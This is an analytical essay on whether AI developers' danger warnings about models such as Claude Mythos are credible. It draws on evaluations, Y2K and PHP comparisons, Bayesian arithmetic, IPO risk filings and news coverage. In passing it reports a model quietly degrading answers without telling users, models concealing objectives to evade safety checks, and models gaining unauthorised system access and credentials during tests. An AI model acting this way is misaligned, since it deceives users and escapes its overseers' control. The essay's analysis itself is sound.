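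Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, asked for a comparison of Mythos with existing automated tools and for its false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Anthropic had provided neither. She added that withholding the model even from independent evaluators made it harder for experts to validate the company's claims.

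The missing rate matters because a tool that finds 50 real flaws saves experts weeks of work if it reports 60 in total, but creates weeks of work if it reports 1,000. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made the same point by comparing Anthropic's examples to "a highlight reel". The closest figure to such a rate in Anthropic's April documents came from human experts who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

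Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* complained that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just those 198 reviews. The problem is how the reports were chosen rather than how many there were. Anthropic sent its experts the reports that looked most serious, whereas 198 reports drawn at random would have given a result accurate to within about four or five percentage points. Agreement about severity also does not show how many reports were wrong.

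### What testers and maintainers found

The UK's AI Security Institute ran the first independent test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also placed it on a simulated company network and told it to take over the whole system, a 32-step job that would take a person about 20 hours. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

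The simulated network had nobody defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. In May it tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10.

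These two versions explain part of the dispute over whether Mythos was special. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that people who thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good had often seen scores from the early version of Mythos, while the partners in Project Glasswing had received the stronger one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and estimated that the stronger version was seven months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

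Most of those benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on the search. That could raise the count even if Mythos were no better at finding flaws than earlier models. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code. Of the five reports they received from Mythos, only one was a genuine vulnerability, and its severity was low.

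In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He was overconfident, but the evidence on finding flaws did not clearly contradict him. His broader suspicion about Mythos is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding of a large and clear advance in developing exploits.

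On May 22, Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly supplied the rate Khlaaf had said was missing. It gave figures for the company's own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage reached by May 22, 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated them high or critical in severity | 6,202 |
| Experts had assessed them | 1,752 |
| Experts judged them real | 1,587 |
| Experts confirmed them as high or critical | 1,094 |
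| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers (estimate) | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired them | 75 |

About 9% of the assessed reports were false alarms, and more than a third were either false or less serious than the model had rated them. A 9% false-alarm rate is good for a tool of this kind, but it presumably covers only reports that had passed the model's own filter. The question raised on Schneier's blog was about the unfiltered output. The filtered rate matters more to a maintainer who already has many reports to review.

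Schneier found the small number of repairs "weird". Anthropic pointed out that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were still well within the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and that some had asked it to slow down. The partners, who were repairing their own software, moved faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

Open-source repairs remained slow after the 90 days. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of flaws almost five months after the launch. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings of all severities and listed 2,736 of them. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.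 Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, while its list showed 202.

He thought the withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that more than 91% of its assessed findings were real. They may, but withdrawn findings and duplicates made up 9% of the list, almost exactly what the claim would predict. Their share of closed cases was 55%, which overstates the errors because a withdrawal takes an email and a repair takes weeks of work. The 9% could still rise as maintainers get through the other 2,000 or so reports. The disagreement over severity is more damaging, because the claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws alarmed people in April, and the people who know the software best agreed with the model's severity ratings much less often than Anthropic's contractors had.

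### From Glasswing to a public model

On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a model like Mythos to go on general sale, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. A week later it released such a model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes two versions of the same model, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Software screened each request to Fable 5, which refused requests about security, biology or chemistry or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

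A week is a short time to solve a problem that Anthropic had just called "a major challenge", so the company most likely settled for a cruder solution. In June it had wanted safeguards precise enough to let defenders work while stopping attackers. Fable 5 blocked both from using its full abilities, unless they got round the filter. The public therefore did not receive the hacking skills that Anthropic had warned about in April, and the release does not show that the warning was false. It does show that a company with a product to sell can move very quickly from saying "not yet" to releasing a model.

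Another restriction looked less like a way to protect the public. When users asked for help with building advanced AI, Fable 5 at first gave them worse answers without telling them. Researchers were furious, and Anthropic changed the model to either refuse openly or pass the request to Opus 4.8. A US export-control order in June then temporarily suspended access to both new models. By October 6, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to models with fewer restrictions, and Project Glasswing members moved into that scheme.

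No major attack carried out with Mythos Preview has come to light. Sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe followed. This is useful evidence because GPT-5.5 was a strong hacking model, but it was weaker at writing exploits than the version of Mythos that Anthropic withheld. The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British tests, is a closer comparison, but it came out only in the autumn, after defenders had had months to repair their software. If nothing terrible happens, people will still disagree about whether that is because Mythos was never dangerous or because defenders used those months well.

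### Why a heeded warning can look false

The year 2000 computer problem produced the same argument. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1975 became 75. In 2000, their programs might read 00 as 1900 and calculate that a woman born in 1970 was minus 70 years old. Governments and companies spent years correcting their software, at a commonly estimated cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people decided the experts had invented the danger.

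A calm outcome is weak evidence against a warning if people took precautions. Suppose a listener thinks a warning is 50% likely to be sound. If it is sound, the chance of disaster is 80% when nobody acts and 10% when people do. If it is unsound, there will be no disaster either way. When nobody acts and no disaster follows, her confidence in the warning should fall to about 17%. When people act and the outcome looks the same, it should fall only to about 47%.

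She can learn more from the programmers who searched for two-digit years. They found enormous numbers of them, so the fault was certainly real. She can also look at Italy, which spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. That suggests some of the money was wasted, but Italians used much of the same imported software, which its makers had already corrected. Missed faults could do real harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

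The same two checks help with an AI case from October 2026. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes how two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, set off a worldwide rush to install updates. An attacker could use them to take control of a server without a password. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did. PHP's developers published emergency fixes on October 21, and many website owners, including government agencies and media organisations, took their sites offline the same day. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, stressed that the shutdowns were precautions, not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites.

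SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. By December 3, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a "real emergency or mass hysteria".

The flaws were real, since PHP's developers had to repair them, and there is good evidence that attackers wanted to use them. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies saw attempts before the fixes came out. A day later, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) dated the first attempts to October 17 and wrote that "mass activity" began soon after the fixes. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) also described attackers as actively using the flaws.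 Mass activity doesn't necessarily mean that many attacks succeeded, because an attacker's program can try a million servers in an afternoon and find nearly all of them protected or switched off.

The decoys are the most informative part because they show what happened to servers without the fix, and they suggest that many more sites would have been hacked if their owners had done nothing. They do not show that every shutdown was necessary, since a site that had installed the update within an hour gained little by staying offline all day. Many servers still run old versions of PHP, and what happens to them over the coming months will be better evidence than October's calm.

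This defence of heeded warnings is open to abuse. If people treat every disaster as proof that the warning was right, and every calm year as proof that the precautions worked, the warning can never be shown to be wrong. A company can avoid this by saying beforehand what it expects to happen to people who take no precautions, and by when. Anthropic came close to doing so on June 2, when it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that without safeguards cyberattacks could become much more frequent. Anyone can check the first prediction, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is early evidence for it. No outcome could disprove the second, because Anthropic said only that attacks "could" increase.

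### The opposite error

Stories about false alarms leave out the times when people expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. By Todd's account, a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18.

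His own forecasts were among the errors. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

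Todd has long argued that transformative AI may come soon, and he chose which forecasts to score, so checks by others are helpful. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, assessed their own scenario of very rapid progress, which most people considered extreme. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most of the benchmarks it examined. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where forecasters guessed 20 percentage points too low. Hacking is the skill at issue with Mythos, so this error is a reason not to assume that a surprising claim about the model's hacking ability must be inflated.

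These forecasts are evidence only about whether the capability is real. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and that they were right. A person can badly underestimate what models will be able to do and still correctly predict that little will change in the short run, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The scores are therefore strong evidence against dismissing a warning because the model "can't really do that", but weak evidence that disaster will follow if it can.

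The table compares the two warnings about models with the two cases of software repair. For the repairs, "capability" means the fault's power to cause damage.

| Warning | Was the capability real? | Was harm plausible? | Did harm follow? | Would it have followed without precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, especially when a person selected the text | Yes, on a modest scale | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, though misuse was hard to detect | Probably little, since others could build the model and no major campaign followed its full release |
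| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes for writing exploits; the advance in finding flaws is less certain | Yes for weakly defended networks; unknown for well-defended ones | No major attack with it has come to light | Unknown; GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe, but it was the weaker model |
| PHP flaws, October 2026 | Yes | Yes, since attackers were trying before the fixes came out | Attackers broke into decoy servers; no reports of mass exploitation by October 26 | Probably, for many sites without the update |
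| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Yes, though its likely scale is disputed | Scattered failures, some of them serious | Some, though less than the spending implied |

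## Whether companies gain by calling their models dangerous

People have to judge a new warning before they can see how it turns out, and they often know that the speaker has something to sell. When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman warned of catastrophe in September 2026, both their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, six weeks after Amodei's essay.

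### How much an interested warning should count

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a belief in the light of new evidence. For a warning W and a danger D, it runs:

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given no D) × P(no D)]

Suppose a listener expects 20 of 100 new models to be seriously dangerous. Their maker would warn of danger in 18 of those 20 (90%) and in 48 of the 80 safe ones (60%), so 18 of its 66 warnings would be justified. On hearing a warning, the listener should raise her estimate that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 27%.

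An outside evaluator with nothing to sell might warn about 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Then 16 of its 24 warnings would be justified, so the same listener, on hearing one, should put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 67%. The evaluator's warning is far stronger evidence than the company's because the evaluator rarely warns about safe models, even though it misses more dangerous ones than the company does.

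| Who warns | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Company with something to gain | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Company that warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Company that hides real dangers and boasts of false ones | 40% | 60% | 14% |

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often Anthropic or OpenAI would warn about a safe model, and much of the disagreement over their motives is about that rate.

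If a company would issue a warning whether or not its model was dangerous, the listener's estimate of the danger should stay at 20%, not fall to zero. A warning is evidence of safety only if the company warns less often about dangerous models than about safe ones, as in the last row. A company might do this because warning about a real danger could lead to lawsuits, while warning about an imaginary one would only bring publicity. But a critic who believes companies behave this way needs an argument beyond their motive to advertise.

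### What the companies may gain

People who argue that companies gain by calling their models dangerous usually cite Anthropic's valuation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company had just passed OpenAI to become the most valuable AI startup, at nearly $1 trillion. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, gives the figure as $965 billion. Anthropic was still withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public at the time, so its warnings had not scared investors away.

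Whether the warnings attracted investors is much harder to establish. In a TechCrunch discussion that ifeng Tech summarised in September, the editor Kirsten Korosec suggested that companies may be showing off, perhaps without meaning to, when they describe models breaking their limits. The market might then pay more for a model because it is dangerous. Luccioni and LaCroix call the alarm "sophisticated marketing hype", but they assert its effect on market value without measuring it. Serazio argues that fear sells, sincere or not, but doesn't measure that effect either.

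Revenue growth could explain investors' interest in Anthropic without any claims that its models are dangerous. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the previous quarter. Some investors even found this disappointing. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, estimates from prediction markets that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4%.

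A reputation for danger and a reputation for care may affect customers differently. A bank choosing a chatbot wants the supplier least likely to embarrass it. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The State of AI, a trade publication, argues that talk of existential risk was for years an easy way for Anthropic to stand out from its competitors. Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy AI. But it also told them that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports.

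Security customers are a better case for the view that a model's danger itself attracts buyers. A commentary, *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), calls Anthropic's description of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June "the language of critical systems." All of them could become paying customers, and Anthropic's warning gave them an urgent reason to want the product. Measuring the gain would require knowing how many went on to pay, and how many of those would have paid for a strong security tool without the warning.

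The warnings also brought attention, which is hard to control and in this case included a call for regulation. On September 10, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) noted that fear of AI "broke containment" and that even the singer Sheryl Crow had joined in. The British politician Darren Jones then called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes his letter, which mentions fears of "the end of humanity" and suspicions of "marketing hype", and concludes, "Either way, governments must now step in".

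### What it costs them

Political hostility is the most visible drawback. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reported, and David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Anthropic's worst fight with the government, however, began over how the Pentagon could use its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". *AI, at a Crossroads* adds that the Pentagon's contractors could no longer use Claude.

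A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It told investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. These are real costs, but Anthropic incurred them by limiting what a customer could do. It could have signed the Pentagon's terms and still issued all its warnings about extinction.

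The June order that forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two new models is more closely connected to the company's warnings. According to Sherwood News, officials had given Anthropic "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic played this down and said the technique might also affect models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But fears of misuse were already high, partly because Anthropic had spent the spring describing what Mythos could do. Those warnings also left the company less room to object when officials acted.

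Warnings also create legal exposure. If a model helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers will want to show that the developer could have foreseen it, and a public warning would be strong evidence. Insurance may not cover the damages. Anthropic says in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, could cover.

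### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic wrote in the risk section of its prospectus, part of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on October 26, that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if they were misused, weaponised or replicated, or operated with a high degree of autonomy. It acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

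Under American law, such a document is a different kind of evidence from a speech. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in an offering sue if the registration statement contains a false statement about something important or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An investor would be very unlikely to win such a case over what Amodei told the Security Council about humanity's future.

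The State of AI infers that a prospectus tests a company's candour in a way that years of essays did not. It is a weaker test of the company's predictions than that suggests, because companies list even remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. If lawyers would include the sentence about humanity in 99% of cases where the danger is serious and 90% where it is not, a reader who had put the chance of serious danger at 20% should raise it to only about 22%.

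The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how dangerous its products are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400, and few people consider that company a threat to civilisation. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

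A filing is much better evidence about past events than about future risks, because false claims about the past are easier to disprove. A company can also be sued for presenting a known event as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for warning of data leaks in general terms after it had allegedly discovered one. This gives weight to Anthropic's disclosure, reported by Mills, that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during security tests. One model found a password, used it to gain an administrator's powers, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

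Readers disagreed about the tone. Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures that any company had made before going public. Mowshowitz thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating problems of alignment as ordinary ones. Both can be right, since Nolan was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz knew how Anthropic usually talks. (Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.)

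If Mowshowitz is right, the filing counts against the theory that talk of extinction sells shares. A company that believed the theory would emphasize extinction most to the people buying its shares, and Anthropic seems to have played it down. Cautious lawyers may account for part of that. The founders' own letter in the prospectus is closer to a pitch. They write that AI harnesses "cognition itself", and the danger serves to establish AI's power when they write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

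The rules also determine whose losses the document covers. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, joked in September that Anthropic's lawyers must be working out how to write that the technology might wipe out humanity and that this would hurt the business. Anthropic comes close to saying this in the finished text, where it warns that AI might progress faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard it, and that this could adversely affect its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The filing leaves this out because its purpose is to inform investors, who need to know that a blackout caused by AI might depress the share price, rather than the people affected, who would want to know how long the blackout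 might last.

### Acts that a disbeliever would avoid

People can easily say things they don't mean, so economists look for costly signals, which are acts that are much easier for sincere people to take than for insincere ones. For example, a ten-year guarantee costs the maker of a good kettle very little but would ruin the maker of a bad one. Expense alone is not enough, because the maker of a bad kettle can also run an expensive television campaign and earn the money back in sales. To judge whether an AI developer believes its own warning, it is useful to look for acts it would be unlikely to take if it thought the warning was false.

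A restricted release is only partial evidence that a company believes its own warnings. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview for about two months and offered its partners up to $100 million in free use. But a company that didn't believe the model was dangerous might also have restricted it, since scarcity makes a product look special and the partners were desirable customers. Anthropic was also short of computing power. It admits in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much it would need, and a company that cannot serve everyone loses less by turning people away. If the model would have earned $1 billion in those two months, an increase of just over 0.1% in a $965 billion valuation would be worth as much to shareholders. A longer restriction would be more convincing, especially if it continued after a rival began selling an equally capable model.

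Pausing a training run can hurt a developer more, because it loses ground to rivals and still has to pay for its chips. Mills notes that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. But a developer can still use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face intrusion is weak evidence of concern about extinction, because many companies without that concern would also pause on their lawyers' advice after a public embarrassment. OpenAI's decision to keep some of its largest runs on hold is stronger evidence.

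A promise to pause development is weaker evidence than an actual pause that a company believes its models are dangerous. If a company can break the promise without penalty, the promise is little evidence of that belief, because a company that doesn't hold it could promise the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties the development of more capable models to safety measures, and employees told one critic that it "binds them to a mast." *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the original text only implied a pause and let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical limits with vaguer thresholds, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes critics who say that Anthropic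 also dropped a commitment to plan for pauses without openly acknowledging the change.

Spending on safety would be a more continuous signal. The Straits Times reports that the prospectus did not include the amount, but that Anthropic had earlier said safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. That seems low for a company whose chief executive thinks the chance of disaster is at least 10%. But one week is weak evidence, and a researcher studying how a model behaves may need far less computing than one training its successor.

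Anthropic's legal form could also reduce what some investors will pay for its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), because a public benefit corporation must weigh the good of humanity against its shareholders' profits. A trust with no financial stake will choose most of the board, but the founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Founders tend to like that kind of control whatever they believe about AI, and Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting them overrule the trust if the employees support them.

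Jacob Coxon's resignation is the clearest costly signal among the three most cited acts, because he bore the cost himself. Technology companies usually grant employees shares that they earn over about four years, often with nothing before the first anniversary. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026. He gave up his salary and, if his terms were typical, his entire share grant, weeks before the company filed to go public. A researcher who thought the danger was a marketing story would have had good reason to stay. Fame and a new career as a campaigner may make up for some of the loss, but few people could count on that in advance.

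Such an act shows sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Suppose a well-informed researcher would become this alarmed in 70% of cases where the danger is serious and in 35% of cases where it is not. Even if Coxon's resignation proved his sincerity beyond doubt, a listener who had put the chance of serious danger at 20% should raise it only to about 33%. The number of people who could have resigned also matters. Among thousands of employees, a few will be frightened enough to leave even when the danger is small, and the public hears about them but not about the colleagues who looked at the same models and stayed. If many senior people left independently, for similar technical reasons, the listener should raise her estimate much more.

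### Share prices and dates

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, its shares had no public market. The $965 billion was a private valuation, which depends on a relatively small number of investors. Once a share trades publicly, its price reflects expected profits, competition and regulation all at once. If the price jumps after a company announces an alarming new model, buyers may simply have learned that the model is good, and the price would rise in the same way whether the warning was honest or cynical.

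Prices are especially uninformative about extinction. Let a share and a government bond each be worth $100 if humanity survives and nothing if it does not. A 10% chance of extinction lowers both to $90, so one share still buys exactly one bond. An investor who was sure of doom could not profit by betting against Anthropic either, since nobody would be left to pay. A calm market is therefore no evidence that the danger is small. (It can carry some information about lesser disasters, which would bring lawsuits and strict new laws while leaving investors alive to lose money.)

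Dates are also misleading, because a warning can fall close to a financial event by chance. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing, and the next day it warned that many companies would soon have models like Mythos. If the company issues such warnings about once a month, every filing or funding round falls within roughly two weeks of one.

The warnings also go back well before the share sale. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported Amodei's fear that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" without the maturity to use it. Amodei has written that Anthropic already saw possible threats to humanity in 2023 and 2024. That counts against the idea that he invented the danger for the share sale, but it does not rule out a commercial motive, because Anthropic was raising money in those years too. The companies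 also did not control all the events of the autumn. O'Kane thought the Hugging Face intrusion looked more like a loss of control than a polished promotion, and Coxon chose the date of his own resignation.

Better evidence of motive would come from inside the companies, such as messages about timing a warning around a share sale, or drafts that exaggerate the danger found in tests.

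## How news coverage drops half of the claim

Few people read an AI company's technical reports. Most people usually learn of a warning from a headline, a television clip or somebody's comment, after several people have shortened it. Shortening most easily removes the link between the two halves of the claim, that a model is dangerous because of something it can do. If a headline mentions a researcher's fear of extinction but not the ability behind that fear, readers can only decide whether to trust him.

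The claims about Claude Mythos lost detail between Anthropic's technical account and the headlines. The technical account of the Firefox test mentioned that the browser's sandboxing was switched off, but the company's announcement left out the test conditions and claimed more broadly that AI could now outdo almost everyone at hacking. Anthropic also held private meetings in Washington, and outsiders cannot compare what it said there with the documents. In later headlines, one critic asked whether Mythos was "terrifying" or just hype, and another assured readers that it was not a "sentient super-hacker", although Anthropic had claimed it was skilled, not sentient. Someone who saw only those headlines would not learn whether the model could break into a browser.

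### Exaggeration that starts before the newsroom

In a study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) measured this kind of change in health news. They collected 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal papers behind them and 668 related news stories. They then checked whether each release and story exaggerated the paper by presenting a correlation as a cause, adding advice, or applying a result from animals to people. For example, if a paper finds that people who drink more coffee have fewer heart attacks, the claim "coffee prevents heart attacks" turns a correlation into a cause, and "drink three cups a day" adds advice.

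| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If each of 100 press releases led to one story, about 33 stories would contain exaggerated advice, and about 23 of those would come from releases that already contained it. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so the universities seem to have gained little from exaggerating.

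The study is observational, so it does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. A scientist may have made the same exaggerated claim directly to the reporter, and journalists may be inclined to exaggerate the same subjects that press officers do. Still, the difference between 86% and 10% makes it hard to put most of the blame on reporters.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI. A health story reports on a published paper that shows what the researchers found, but many AI warnings are personal forecasts without a paper, and nobody can yet check a forecast about 2036 against data. Sumner and colleagues also counted only exaggeration, so their method would miss a story that made a well-supported danger sound trivial. Their study does suggest checking the source before blaming the headline, because the source may already contain the alarming words.

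### What researchers have counted in AI news

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which risks the news covers. They searched for English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After removing press-release sites and news aggregators, they had 178,172 links but could retrieve only 31,252 articles (17.5%) because the rest had vanished or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The sample therefore leans towards free news, which may be what most people see.

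The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, good or bad, on people or society. They checked its choices against 300 articles they had labelled by hand, and it scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It found effects in 20,935 articles, about two thirds of the total. GPT-4o then summarised the harmful effects and sorted them into the categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks.

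Socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as lost jobs and energy use, were the most common category overall, though they made up a much smaller share in Israeli and Indian outlets. In the United States, left-leaning outlets also covered these harms most, while right-leaning outlets focused most on malicious actors and misuse. Coverage of extinction therefore does not seem to have crowded everyday harms out of the news before late 2024. Allaham and colleagues analysed only harmful effects, so their results cannot show whether AI coverage as a whole was gloomy or enthusiastic.

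In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They ran topic models, programs that group texts by the meanings of their words, on millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after public interest had surged. They found three recurring debates. The first, about method, is whether people design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The second, about mind, is whether AI is a tool or something more like a person. The third, about morality, is mainly whether to slow development down or speed it up. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on familiar frames. A statement that a model is both useful and dangerous fits badly into a debate about how fast to develop AI.

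They also describe a study by Gilardi and colleagues, who examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism (the view that faster progress is better), immediate societal risks, and balanced risks. The list helps sort stories, and its last item at least allows for a story that treats more than one kind of risk fairly, but it doesn't show how many stories use each narrative.

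None of this research shows that AI news as a whole tends towards alarm, promotion or balance. The older studies these two papers review reached different conclusions. In 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, Fast and Horvitz found growing worry about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Vergeer found that Dutch business newspapers covered AI more favourably than national ones, and Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines. The tone seems to depend a good deal on the publisher and its audience. All of this work predates September 2026, when the subject became front-page news.

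### Seven posts and a number

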